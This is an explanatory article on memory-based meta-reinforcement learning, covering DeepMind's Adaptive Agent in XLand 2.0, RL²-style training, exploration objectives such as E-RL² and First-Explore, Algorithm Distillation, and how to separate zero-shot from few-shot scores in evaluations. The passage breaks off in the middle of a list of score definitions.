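# Few-shot adaptation and zero-shot generalisation in memory-based reinforcement learning agents

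## Agents that learn a new task through memory

Memory-based meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many different tasks so that it can learn an unfamiliar one within a few attempts. The agent stores what it finds out about the new task in a memory that it carries from one attempt to the next, while the weights of its neural network stay fixed. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes such an agent, DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA). In a simulated landscape, AdA tries out objects whose behaviour it does not know, and it usually does better on later attempts than on the first.

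The method is a response to the slowness of ordinary reinforcement learning. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *RL²* that the best agents for Atari video games needed tens of thousands of games, or nearly 40 days of nonstop play, to master a single title, while a human player needed two hours. They attributed the difference largely to the prior knowledge of the world that people bring to a new game and the agent lacked. Training across many tasks is a way to give the agent such knowledge in advance.

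### Tasks, policies and memory

A reinforcement learning agent acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) use a racing game as their example in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. The game's state at each moment includes the track, the car's speed and the time since the start. The agent picks an action, such as steering or braking, and the game moves to the next state. The reward is one at the finish line and zero everywhere else. A discount factor makes a late reward worth less than an early one, so the agent does better by driving fast. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions.

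A task is one environment with fixed rules and a fixed goal. Driving the same car with weaker brakes is a different task, because the same action has a different effect.

Often the agent cannot see everything that matters, which is called partial observability. The driver cannot see past the next bend, and may not know how good the brakes are. The view changes from second to second, but the brakes stay the same throughout the task, so whatever the agent learns about them on one attempt is still true on the next. Duan and colleagues treat the whole problem as one large, partly observable problem in which the hidden part is which task the agent is in.

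An agent can store what it learns in two places. The weights are the numbers that define its neural network, and training adjusts them slowly, in many small corrections. The memory is a record of what has happened recently, and it changes with every step the agent takes. Duan and colleagues used a recurrent network, which passes an internal state on from each step to the next. AdA has a Transformer, which keeps a store of its own recent activations and looks back over them. In both cases the policy depends on the history as well as on the current observation:

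$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid h_t,\,o_t),\qquad h_t=\big\{(o_i,a_i,r_i)\big\}_{i<t}$$

Here $h_t$ is the history, which lists the observation $o_i$, action $a_i$ and reward $r_i$ of every earlier step $i$ in order, and $\theta$ denotes the weights. The weights stay fixed on a new task, so any difference between the agent's behaviour on its first and third attempts must come from the longer history or from chance.

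An agent can learn a new task from its history only if that history contains the information the task requires. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on bandit problems, in which the agent must find out which of two levers gives a reward more often. When they removed only the reward from the network's inputs, performance fell to chance because the network could not tell which lever was better.

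### Trials and episodes

A trial is one attempt at a task, from reset to termination. An episode is *k* consecutive trials on the same task, where *k* is the trial budget. The environment resets to its starting state after each trial, but the agent's memory resets only between episodes.

In a maze experiment by Duan and colleagues, an agent had two trials to find a target in each randomly generated maze. It lost a little reward at every time step, so the best strategy was to search efficiently in the first trial and go straight to the target in the second. On 1,000 small mazes generated separately from the training mazes, the agent's successful runs averaged 52.4 steps in the first trial and 39.1 in the second. Three more trials, which it had never had in training, brought no further improvement (43.9 steps in the fifth). The agent occasionally forgot where the target was and searched the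 maze again.

Duan and colleagues use "trial" and "episode" the other way round. Bauer and colleagues reversed that convention so that "trial" would match its use in research on human behaviour.

| | One attempt at a task | A run of attempts with memory kept |
|---|---|---|
| Usage from here on | trial | episode |
| Bauer and colleagues | trial | episode |
| Wang and colleagues | trial | episode |
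| Duan and colleagues | episode | trial |

The difference can change what a result means. "Five episodes" in Duan and colleagues means five attempts at one task with memory kept between them, while in Bauer and colleagues it means five separate runs, each starting with an empty memory. The length of a trial also varies within one convention. In the bandit experiments of Wang and colleagues, a trial is a single pull of a lever, while in AdA's tasks it lasts between 10 and 40 seconds.

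### Zero-shot generalisation and few-shot adaptation

Bauer and colleagues require two abilities of an adaptive agent, and they measure both on held-out tasks, meaning tasks kept out of training. Zero-shot generalisation is the agent's score when it gets only one trial. Few-shot adaptation is the improvement in its score as the trial budget grows. For each budget they count the last trial only, since that is where the benefit of earlier experience should appear. (A score is the reward divided by an estimate of the best reward achievable on that task.)

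The zero-shot score is the score with a trial budget of one, and the few-shot score is the score in the last trial of a longer episode. The adaptation gain is the few-shot score minus the zero-shot score on the same task. The first-trial score, which is the score in trial 1 of a longer episode, is easily mistaken for the zero-shot score. The two can differ because AdA receives the number of remaining trials as an input. When seven more trials remain, it can use the first to explore, which may lower its reward in that trial.

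"Zero" in "zero-shot" refers to the number of earlier trials. The agent can still learn during its first trial because its memory also works within a trial. In a 40-second trial, for example, it can try something, see it fail and try something else.

3 Spheres Jumbled, one of AdA's test tasks, shows why a zero-shot score is not enough to evaluate an agent. The world contains three spheres, and holding one of them makes the goal object appear. The agent does not know which one, and it has time to reach only one sphere in each 10-second trial. With a single trial, even a perfect agent succeeds one time in three. With two trials, it has either found the right sphere already (probability 1/3) or it chooses between the remaining two, so its chance of success in the last trial is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. With three trials, it can be certain of success in the last one. An agent without memory has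 a one-third chance in every trial, however many it gets. A low zero-shot score on this task therefore does not indicate a flaw in the agent, and the adaptation gain is more informative.

Few-shot adaptation through memory differs from fine-tuning, which changes a network's weights through further training on the new task. AdA's weights stay the same throughout an episode. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned an earlier DeepMind agent on new tasks for 100 million steps each, which took about 30 minutes of computing in their set-up and improved its performance drastically. By comparison, thirteen trials of AdA's longest tasks take 3,900 steps.

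It also differs from few-shot prompting, in which a language model is given some worked examples before the actual question. The weights stay fixed there too, but someone else supplies the experience, so the agent does not have to find anything out. Bauer and colleagues tried this with AdA by having a fine-tuned teacher play the first trial while AdA received the observations, after which AdA took over. On the median task, AdA did worse in the second trial than the teacher had in the first, but better than it did without a demonstration. In one navigation task shown on the project's website, AdA on its own tends to keep exploring the left-hand path, trial after trial, and gets no reward. After one demonstration by a human expert, it reliably reaches the goal. This ability is useful, but a score obtained this way is weak evidence of how well the agent explores. Bauer and colleagues call the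 procedure "zero-shot prompting", but the name is confusing because it is unrelated to a trial budget of one.

Learning of this kind is now called "in-context reinforcement learning". Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, define it in a similar way. The agent's weights must stay fixed at test time, and the context must contain evidence from which the agent can improve its later decisions, so merely conditioning on a prompt does not qualify. Their definition is wider, however, because it counts demonstrations as evidence.

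### XLand 2.0

AdA's tasks come from XLand 2.0, a simulator that generates three-dimensional worlds with varied terrain. The agent sees these worlds in the first person. They contain simple objects such as cubes, spheres and pyramids in black, purple or yellow. Each task's goal is a condition on the world, for example that the player holds a black cube or that two particular objects are near each other. The agent receives an encoding of the goal and earns reward for every frame in which the condition is true.

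The main addition to the first version of XLand is a system of production rules. Each rule has a condition and a (possibly empty) list of objects to create. When the condition is met, the objects named in it disappear and the new ones replace them. A rule might turn a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple cube when the two come near each other. Some rules are dead ends that use up objects the player needs, which can make the task unsolvable until the next reset. Bauer and colleagues conservatively estimate that goals and rules combine into at least 10⁴⁰ different tasks.

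Task designers can show these rules to the player or hide them, which makes memory valuable. They can hide a rule completely, so that the player knows only that it exists. They can also hide a particular object wherever it occurs in the rules, or the relation that the objects must satisfy. The four "Same Signature" test tasks have the same world, objects, goal and number of hidden rules, so they look identical at the first step, and the player can discover which task it has only by acting. In one, the player only has to bring together two objects of matching colour. In another it must trigger three rules, and in a third, two of the three rules are dead ends.

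To ensure that the test tasks were held out, Bauer and colleagues discarded any whose combination of goal and production rules also occurred in the training set. AdA was therefore tested on new combinations of familiar shapes, colours and kinds of relation.

### An example: Wrong Pair Disappears

In the task Wrong Pair Disappears the player has to hold a black cube, but at the start there is no black cube in the world. Two hidden rules apply. In an easier variant, which conceals only the input objects, Bauer and colleagues write them like this:

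- touch(?1, ?2) → black cube
- touch(?3, ?2) → nothing

The question marks stand for unknown objects. One pair produces the cube when its objects touch, and the other pair vanishes. Object 2 belongs to both pairs, so a player who tries the wrong pair loses an object needed for the right one. The terrain adds to the difficulty because visibility is poor and the player cannot climb back up the drops.

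Bauer and colleagues show one episode of three trials. In the first, AdA experiments with the objects, runs into the dead end and gets a reward of 0. The reset restores the objects, but AdA keeps the 20 seconds of experience in its memory. In the second trial, it makes the cube and collects 13. In the third, it repeats the solution more efficiently, so it holds the cube for longer and collects 16. (These are raw rewards, so they can exceed 1.) The trials correspond to three phases that Bauer and colleagues observed in many of their test tasks: exploration, first success and refinement.

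A single episode like this is weak evidence of memory, because a memoryless agent picking one of the two pairs at random in every trial would fail first and succeed second a quarter of the time. The average over repeated runs is better evidence. On this task, AdA's average reward in the last trial rose with the number of trials it was allowed, and with eight trials it came close to that of an agent fine-tuned for the task.

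### A short history

The idea that a network can learn with its weights held constant is older than deep reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trace their approach to work by Hochreiter and colleagues in 2001, in which a recurrent network learned new mathematical functions from examples. Duan and colleagues (Berkeley and OpenAI) and Wang and colleagues (DeepMind) both applied the idea to reinforcement learning in November 2016. Their tasks were small, mostly bandits and simple mazes. In 2021, Stooke and colleagues introduced the first XLand and trained agents on a vast range of its games, but tested them mainly zero-shot and did not give them the reward as an input. In 2023, AdA combined the two approaches by giving an agent in XLand repeated trials and a memory that lasts through them (the next section describes the training). As of 2026, language-model agents have also been trained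 over several attempts at the same task. Run and Ding treat language-model agents as "bridge cases", which belong to the field only if feedback on their actions changes what they do later.

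## How an agent is trained to improve from one trial to the next

AdA is trained on the total reward from all the trials in an episode, so it learns to use early trials to do better in later ones. An agent that explores and remembers earns more over a whole episode, so training strengthens both behaviours even though AdA's designers did not program them.

### The training loop

The loop comes from the RL² method of Duan and colleagues, and AdA's training keeps its outline:

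1. The training program draws a task and a trial budget *k*.
2. The agent starts with an empty memory and plays the first trial.
3. The environment resets, the memory does not, and the next trial on the same task begins.
4. After *k* trials the program clears the memory.
5. The learning algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions which led to more reward over the episode become more likely.

The loop then starts again with another task. Once training is over, step 5 drops out.

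For step 1, Bauer and colleagues generated a pool of 25 billion tasks in advance by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 sets of goals and rules. They built each set backwards from the goal, adding a chain of one to four production rules that the player must trigger in sequence to obtain the objects in the goal. They then added useless objects and dead-end rules, and randomly chose which parts of the rules to hide. The agent learns from the dead-end rules not to trigger every rule it comes across.

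Step 5 maximises the expected reward of the whole episode. For trials of equal length, the objective is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k}\;\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{(i-1)T+t}\,r_{i,t}\right]$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the reward at step $t$ of trial $i$, $T$ is the number of steps in a trial and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The average runs over tasks, trial budgets and the random events within an episode.

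The discount exponent counts steps from the start of the episode, so discounting continues across trial boundaries. Ordinary reinforcement learning code ends the sum of rewards when a trial ends, because nothing after the reset depends on what came before. Here, the agent's memory carries over, so later trials do depend on earlier ones. If the sum ended at the boundary, a reward in trial 2 could never strengthen an action in trial 1. The agent might still learn to use information it happened to find, but it would have no incentive to look for it.

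### A safe lever and two boxes

The number of trials in an episode can change the best first move. For example, suppose that the agent makes one choice per trial, between a lever and two boxes. The lever always gives a reward of 0.6. One box gives 1 and the other gives 0. Each box is equally likely to be the better one, and the contents stay the same throughout the episode.

With a single trial the agent should pull the lever, because a box pays only 0.5 on average. With two trials it should open a box first. Half the time the box pays 1, and the agent opens it again for a total of 2. Otherwise it gets 0, but it now knows that the other box pays, so its total is 1. The average is 1.5, against 1.2 for pulling the lever twice. The advantage grows with the budget:

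| Trial budget | Lever in every trial | A box first, then the box that pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 5.5 |

An agent that performs this task perfectly has a zero-shot score of 0.6 and a few-shot score of 1 with two trials, so its adaptation gain is 0.4. In the two-trial episode, it scores only 0.5 on the first trial. Using this as the zero-shot score would understate the agent's zero-shot performance and overstate its gain.

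The discount matters as well. Let *g* be the factor by which a reward shrinks when it comes one trial later. Opening a box first is then worth 0.5 + *g*, and pulling the lever twice is worth 0.6 + 0.6*g*. The box is the better choice only if

$$0.5 + g > 0.6 + 0.6g, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad g > 0.25.$$

In a real environment, the discount applies at every step of a trial, so a trial of *T* steps has *g* = γᵀ. AdA's trials last between 75 and 300 steps. A discount of 0.99 per step gives a *g* of 0.47 for the shortest trials and 0.05 for the longest, so an agent facing the lever and the boxes would explore in short trials and not in long ones. For trials of 300 steps, γ would have to exceed about 0.995 for opening a box to be the better choice. The discount alone can cause a failure to explore, so it makes sense to check γ against the trial length before attributing the failure to the agent's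 memory.

### Exploring only as far as it pays

The best strategy in this example is Bayes-optimal. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with a belief about which task it is facing, revises that belief after every observation, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward, including the reward that better information will bring later. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues explain in *VariBAD* (2019) that such an agent explores only as far as this raises its expected return in the time it has left.

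In one illustration, an agent gets six trials of 15 steps in a small grid with a goal in an unknown cell. A Bayes-optimal agent checks the possible cells systematically, and from the second trial on it does as well as an agent that knew the goal from the start. An agent using posterior sampling, a common shortcut, guesses one cell, walks straight to it, and guesses again if the goal is not there. It crosses the same ground repeatedly and needs six trials to match that performance. An agent trained with the method of Zintgraf and colleagues, which trains a separate network to estimate the belief, matches it by the third trial.

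Computing Bayes-optimal behaviour exactly is feasible only for very small problems. The training loop above approximates it without explicitly calculating beliefs. It trains a policy to maximise average return over tasks drawn from a distribution. The Bayes-optimal policy for that distribution is by definition the one with the highest average return, so training would produce Bayes-optimal behaviour if it fully maximised the objective.

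Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether this happens in practice. They trained recurrent networks, in runs of 20 steps, on 14 problems with known optimal solutions: ten prediction problems and four two-armed bandits. The trained networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the optimal agents. Networks that started from different random weights converged on the same behaviour.

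Mikulik and colleagues also examined the network's memory. In a bandit whose levers either give a reward or give nothing, an optimal agent needs to remember only how often each lever has produced each outcome. They trained one mapping from these counts to the network's internal state and another in the opposite direction. In both directions, the translated states produced nearly the right actions. The network had evidently learned to store something equivalent to the counts, although they were not explicitly part of its training.

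These were small problems, and on larger ones training can stop short of the optimum. In the hardest bandit problem that Duan and colleagues tried, with 50 levers and 500 pulls, RL² collected an average total reward of 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index, a classical method that is Bayes-optimal for a closely related problem. When they trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index's choices, it performed as well as that method, so the network could evidently represent the better strategy but reinforcement learning had failed to find it.

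Which strategy is optimal also depends on the training tasks. If one of the boxes had given a reward in 95% of the training episodes, the agent would open that box first, and it would do worse in a test where the odds were reversed.

### How AdA's training fills in the loop

AdA trains with budgets of one to six trials. An agent cannot choose well in the first trial unless it knows whether there will be a second, so AdA's inputs include the number of trials remaining. They also include the time left in the current trial and the time until the last trial begins. Training on a mixture of budgets lets one agent learn both how to act when it has a single trial and how to spread its exploration over several. The trial counter stops at five, and a separate input indicates when more than five trials remain. Bauer and colleagues could therefore test AdA with budgets of 8 and 13, which were not used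 in training, without changing its inputs.

A recurrent network has to compress all its past input into one internal state of fixed size. Hoppmann and Scholz describe such agents as very sensitive to design choices, including how much history the internal state covers, and the right amount differs from task to task. AdA instead uses Transformer-XL, a Transformer variant that can look up any of its stored activations directly. It stores activations from 300 time steps for each of its six layers. Each layer reads activations that already contain information from further back, so in principle the memory reaches 6 × 300 = 1,800 steps. This equals the longest episode in AdA's training, which has six trials of 300 steps. A plain recurrent network did not learn to adapt in AdA's environment.

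Transformers are hard to train with reinforcement learning, so Bauer and colleagues normalised the signals before each layer and added gates, which control how much of a signal passes through.

Step 5 uses a learning algorithm called Muesli, which trains the network to choose actions and to predict the rewards, the expected future return and its own action probabilities for the next four steps. Muesli corrects these predictions by comparing them with what happens and with improved estimates of the best actions. The predictions give the network something to learn from at every step, which probably helps in tasks where most steps bring no reward.

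Most tasks drawn at random from the pool are too easy or too hard for AdA to learn anything from. Bauer and colleagues therefore built the curriculum with prioritised level replay, a method that keeps an archive of the 1,000 most useful tasks found so far. One time in five, the program draws a task from the archive and trains AdA on it. The rest of the time, it draws a new task from the pool and only scores its usefulness. If the new task scores higher than the least useful task in the archive, it replaces that task.

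The measure of usefulness is the agent's prediction error,

$$\left|\,r_t+\gamma\,\hat v_{t+1}-\hat v_t\,\right|,$$

where $\hat v_t$ is the future return that the agent expects at step $t$. A large error suggests that the agent still has something to learn about the task. In a multi-trial episode, however, the errors are large in the early trials simply because the agent is exploring, and it may be exploring perfectly well. By the last trial it has had its chance to learn, so a large error there probably means that its policy is poor. For this reason the curriculum scores each task on the last trial alone. It also compares each score with the usual level for that trial number, because short episodes tend to have larger errors in their last trial and would otherwise fill the archive.

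The last trial determines only which tasks AdA practises on. The weight update still counts the reward from all of them.

Some of AdA's experiments use a simpler filter instead, which runs AdA on each new task ten times, with one trial per run. The filter discards tasks that AdA already does well on and tasks where its reward hardly varies. It therefore discards any task on which AdA always earns nothing in one trial, even if AdA would have adapted and solved it by the fifth.

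For the first 4 billion steps of its training, AdA also learns from a smaller agent, called the teacher. The teacher's Transformer has 23 million parameters, compared with 169 million in the single-player version of AdA, and the teacher has already trained from scratch for 25 billion steps. During this period AdA chooses its own actions. The teacher receives the same history and outputs the probability that it would take each action, and an additional loss term pulls AdA's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher was trained on episodes of several trials, so AdA copies a policy that already adapts.

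This process, known as distillation, lets the large network skip a compute-intensive period of learning the basics. Bauer and colleagues also suspect that networks form poor internal representations early in training that are hard to remove later, and that a teacher helps to prevent this. Without a teacher, their largest network learned poorly.

The complete run took 100 billion steps and about five weeks on 64 of Google's TPU chips, including one week for the teacher. AdA was still improving when the run ended.

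### When exploring costs reward

Whole-episode reward gives a competent agent a reason to explore, but it can discourage exploration early in training, before the agent has learned to use its memory. Norman and Clune identified this problem in *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023). In the example of the lever and the boxes, suppose that an agent opens a box in trial 1 and then chooses the box with the reward in trial 2 with probability *q*. It earns 0.5 + *q* on average, while pulling the lever twice earns 1.2, so exploring is better only if *q* is above 0.7. A beginner that picks a box at random has a *q* of 0.5, so it earns less by exploring, and training pushes it towards the lever. Once it always pulls the lever, it never gets the practice that would raise *q*, so more training does not help.

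Norman and Clune built a bandit problem of this kind. The first lever always gave a reward of 0.5, and the others gave 0 on average, although the best of them gave more than 0.5. In four out of five RL² training runs, the final agent pulled only the first lever and collected exactly 50 over 100 pulls. When the researchers reduced the first lever's reward to 0, RL² did well. Since the rest of the problem stayed the same, this is good evidence that RL² had failed because exploring meant giving up a certain reward.

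Norman and Clune did not test whether AdA shares this weakness, but they suspect it does because its developers observed that it always maximised the reward of the current trial. In many XLand tasks the agent earns nothing until it satisfies the goal, so it gives up little by experimenting first. AdA's results are therefore weak evidence about tasks in which the agent must give up a lot of reward to explore.

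#### Ignoring the reward of exploratory trials

An earlier remedy is E-RL², which Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. They designate some of the trials in each episode as exploratory. The agent still receives the rewards from these trials as inputs and can learn from them about the task. The weight update, however, sets them to zero:

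$$R_t=\sum_{j\ge t}\gamma^{j}\,r_j\,\chi_j,\qquad \chi_j=\begin{cases}0 & \text{in an exploratory trial}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the example with two trials, opening a box in trial 1 now has no downside, because the beginner can still pull the lever in trial 2 and get the 0.6 it would have had anyway. Exploring becomes worthwhile as soon as *q* exceeds 0.6.

Stadie and colleagues tested the method in Krazy World, a grid of coloured tiles that can reward, kill, block or transport the agent. The effect of each colour changes from task to task. The agents had three exploratory trials, and the researchers measured performance in the fourth and fifth on 64 held-out worlds. E-RL² achieved the best final result of the four methods, although its results varied the most early in training. RL² did comparatively badly, and the researchers saw it find one rewarding tile and then stop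 exploring. E-RL² also solved many mazes in a separate set, whereas RL² solved them only sporadically.

The drawback is a sparser learning signal, because most of the episode no longer contributes reward to the update. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the method mainly for cases where a steady immediate reward distracts the agent from exploring.

E-RL² can also explore too much. If the lever gave a reward of 0.9, pulling it twice would earn 1.8, while opening a box first would earn 1.5. E-RL² would still learn to open the box, because it counts only the reward from the last trial, where the box gives 1 and the lever 0.9. This suits a test that scores only the last trial, but not a use in which every attempt has real consequences.

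#### Separate policies for exploring and exploiting

Norman and Clune's own method, First-Explore, trains two policies that share most of one network. The exploit policy tries to earn as much reward as possible in a single trial, given the record of the exploratory trials so far. Training ignores the explore policy's own reward and makes it more likely to repeat exploratory trials after which the exploit policy beat its previous best. After training, Norman and Clune combine the two policies by testing different numbers of exploratory trials on new tasks and keeping the number that gives the highest total reward. This last step takes total reward into account, which E-RL² does not.

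On the bandit problem, First-Explore collected an average reward of 127.7, compared with 56.1 for RL² and 123.3 for Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm. In a harder test, the agent had to find its way through a maze with three marked locations, each of which gave a reward of +1 with 30% probability and −1 otherwise. RL² learned to turn on the spot and visit none of them, so its reward was zero. First-Explore averaged 0.47 out of a possible 0.64.

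First-Explore has limits. It switches from exploring to exploiting after a fixed number of trials, even if it has found the answer sooner. The agent is trained to make each exploratory trial help the very next exploit trial, so it does not learn to explore now in order to explore better later. The explore policy is also not trained to avoid penalties. Norman and Clune give the example of a kitchen robot that endangers people through its mistakes while trying out a recipe. They do not claim that the method trains efficiently.

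The names for these objectives can be confusing. Norman and Clune distinguish "cumulative-reward" methods such as RL² from methods that count only the final trial. They note that a survey by Beck and colleagues calls the first group "zero-shot" meta-reinforcement learning and the second "few-shot", so training an agent on the total reward of ten trials counts as a zero-shot method.

### Imitating a recorded learner

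Another route avoids reinforcement learning across tasks altogether. In Algorithm Distillation, which Laskin, Wang and colleagues introduced in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm first learns each of many tasks separately, from scratch, by changing its weights. The researchers record everything it does along the way, from its first clumsy attempts to its final competence. They then train a Transformer to predict the learner's next action from the preceding part of the record:

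$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta\!\left(a_t^{(n)}\mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},o_t^{(n)}\right)$$

Here $h_{t-1}^{(n)}$ is the history of task $n$ up to the previous step. The recorded learner keeps improving, so the Transformer can predict the learner's actions accurately only if it infers from the history how good the learner has become and what a slightly better learner would do next. On a new task, the history contains the Transformer's own actions, and it improves on them in the same way with its weights fixed.

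The Transformer must see several trials at once for this to work. Within a single trial the learner's skill hardly changes, so there is no improvement to predict. The records must also include the learning itself. As a control, Laskin and colleagues trained the same network on expert behaviour only, and on a ten-armed bandit it did poorly compared with Algorithm Distillation. (The name resembles the distillation in AdA's training, but there the student copies a teacher's current policy, and here it copies a whole course of learning.)

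Algorithm Distillation replaces a difficult optimisation with ordinary supervised prediction, and the Transformer needs no access to the environment while it trains. The method may also depend less on how rewards are distributed in the training tasks. In the bandit experiment, the odd-numbered levers were the good ones 95% of the time in training, and the even-numbered levers were 95% of the time in a second test. RL² and Algorithm Distillation both learned well under the original distribution, but Algorithm Distillation performed better when it was reversed. A plausible reason is that Algorithm Distillation had copied a general-purpose bandit algorithm, while RL² could build the training distribution into its strategy.

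#### The cost of the data

Algorithm Distillation needs many training tasks and records of a separate learner for each one. *XLand-100B* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2024) provides such records for 28,876 tasks in XLand-MiniGrid, a simplified grid version of XLand. The records cover 2.5 billion trials and took 50,000 hours of GPU time to collect. Common methods trained on them still struggled with new and varied tasks.

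Good records were also hard to obtain for this dataset. On the most difficult tasks the learner never earned any reward, so there was no improvement to record. Nikulin and colleagues therefore trained one agent on 65,000 tasks with all the rules visible and started every individual run from it. They then removed tasks on which the final reward was below 0.3. As a result, the records start with an agent that has already been trained, and they leave out tasks that the learner could not master.

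Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2024) introduced an easier way to produce training records in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*. They took a policy that could already do the task, made it act completely at random at first, and gradually reduced the randomness. The resulting records resemble a learning history, although no agent was learning. A Transformer trained on them adapted to new goals in simple grid worlds and could outperform the policies that generated its data. In Dark Room, where the agent searches a 9 × 9 grid for an invisible goal, the best policy in one dataset averaged a reward of 6.36, while the Transformer reached 14.08. The method still requires a reasonably good policy for every training task, and in the first experiments the policies were programs that had been given the goal's location.

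Agents trained on such records often improve slowly. Zisman and colleagues ran their tests for 200 to 1,000 trials, depending on the environment. In *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL*, Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2025) used 100 trials in similar grid worlds, and note that an optimal adaptive agent should solve these tasks within four. An upward curve in such a test is evidence of learning through memory, but not necessarily of few-shot adaptation on AdA's scale.

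### The methods in 2025 and 2026

Recent results favour a return to reinforcement learning objectives when training on recorded data. Tarasov and colleagues kept the Transformer and the records of Algorithm Distillation but trained the network to estimate the future reward of each action, rather than to predict the action that the learner had taken. This improved performance by about 30% on average across more than 150 datasets, and doubled it in XLand-MiniGrid. The most successful variant in the grid worlds lowered its reward estimates for actions that the records seldom contain. Imitation still performed slightly better on some of the smallest datasets.

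RL² remains the reference method for agents that train by interacting with the environment, and Hoppmann and Scholz describe it as the baseline for most methods in the field. Much of the newer work changes the memory. *METTA* (2026), for example, gives the agent an additional neural memory that preserves evidence from earlier trials, and examines how it searches mazes in which only the goal brings a reward. As training progressed, the agent searched more of the maze in the first trial and headed more directly for the goal in later ones. Two earlier agents, TrMRL and ECET, still repeated much the same search from trial to trial at the end of training. The same training loop also works with a language model whose context window serves as the memory, as in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026).

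Step 3 of the training loop resets the environment but never changes the task, so whatever the agent has learned stays true until the episode ends. Training therefore gives the agent no incentive to learn to discount what it remembers, and a better memory does not fix this. Run and Ding point out that when the rules or rewards change partway through, old experience can become misleading, and may become useful again if the earlier conditions return. They argue that the usual tests on held-out tasks cannot detect this weakness, and propose measuring how quickly an agent recovers after a change.

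## How to run a test that separates zero-shot from few-shot performance

The choice of held-out tasks, trial budgets and scored trials determines whether a test of an adaptive agent measures zero-shot generalisation, few-shot adaptation or a mixture of the two.

### What to hold out

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between test tasks that come from the same distribution as the training tasks and those that come from a different one. Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels, is an example of the first kind. Researchers usually train an agent on 200 levels of a game and test it on the full range. The survey also argues that zero-shot generalisation is a class of problems, so a researcher who reports that an agent generalises also has to specify what it generalises to.

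AdA's tests cover both cases. The main test set contains 1,000 tasks from the same generator as the training tasks, with new games (goals and production rules) and new world layouts. The results show how well AdA does on typical tasks from that generator, but very little about how it does in situations the generator rarely produces.

Bauer and colleagues wrote 58 test tasks by hand, 30 for one player and 28 for two. They chose situations that are intuitive to people and require different kinds of behaviour. In Push, Don't Lift, for example, two hidden rules destroy any object the player lifts, so the player has to push the cubes with its body. Almost all the training tasks require lifting. In Spacer Tool, the player must use one object to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. Human players could solve this task, but AdA could not. A random sample from the training distribution would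 probably have missed this failure.

There are few hand-written tasks, and their designers picked them, so the median score on them does not estimate performance on any wider population of tasks. They are most useful one at a time, for finding out what an agent can and cannot do.

A third option is to withhold whole categories of task. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) split the tasks in its grid version of XLand by type of goal. It kept three types for training: holding an object, standing next to an object, and placing two objects on neighbouring tiles. The test set was 4,096 tasks drawn from all the other types. This left about 300,000 of the million tasks in each benchmark for training. An RL² agent did much worse on the new goal types than on the familiar ones, even in the simplest benchmark, which has no production rules.

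This kind of split makes clear what is new. Kirk and colleagues criticise tests that rely entirely on random generation because the researcher cannot control which features of a task change. They recommend combining random generation with features that the researcher sets. But the categories can still overlap. One withheld goal requires one object to be directly above another, which is a stricter version of placing them on neighbouring tiles. An agent that puts the objects on neighbouring tiles in a random direction will achieve this goal about a quarter of the time. The production rules also came from the same types in training and testing, and Nikulin and colleagues expect that withholding some types would widen the gap.

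In small environments, the choice of training tasks can determine the test tasks. Tarasov and colleagues tested their agents in Dark Room on every goal position left out of training. The 9 × 9 grid has 81 cells, so training on 70 goals leaves about ten for testing, most of them close to a training goal. Training on 20 goals leaves about 60. If an agent does better with 70 training goals than with 20, part of the difference may come from the change in test tasks. A fixed test set that no version of the agent trains on avoids this problem.

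Tasks can also influence an agent without being in its training set. Bauer and colleagues used scores on the hand-written tasks to choose the training settings for their best agent. AdA never trained on these tasks, but its scores on them may be slightly inflated. Choosing the settings with a separate set of validation tasks would have avoided this risk.

### What the agent sees and what each reset changes

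Two tests with equally new tasks can measure different things if they give the agent different information. AdA always sees its goal, but it sees only some or none of the rules. In the main XLand-MiniGrid experiments, the agent sees neither the goal nor the rules. It has to find out what earns a reward during its first trial, so a low zero-shot score is expected.

Nikulin and colleagues also tried showing the agent both the goal and the rules. They trained it on 65,536 tasks and tested it on 1,024 new ones. This setup is closer to a pure test of generalisation, since the agent has little left to discover except where things are. The agent could solve simple new tasks, though not optimally, and its 20th percentile score stayed near zero. Hidden information therefore cannot be the only reason such agents do badly on new tasks.

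The adaptation gain depends partly on what changes when the environment resets between trials. In AdA's tasks, every trial starts from the same state except for the direction the player faces, so an agent can improve by remembering where the objects are and which route it took. XLand-MiniGrid moves the objects and doors at every reset and keeps only the walls, the rules and the goal. Remembering where an object was doesn't help there, so the gain is better evidence that the agent has learned how the task works. Running the same tasks with and without moving the objects could show how much of an agent's gain comes from remembering locations.

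### Trial budgets and the last-trial rule

Let $S(k,i)$ be an agent's average score in trial $i$ of an episode with a budget of $k$ trials. The quantities defined earlier are then:

- zero-shot score: $S(1,1)$
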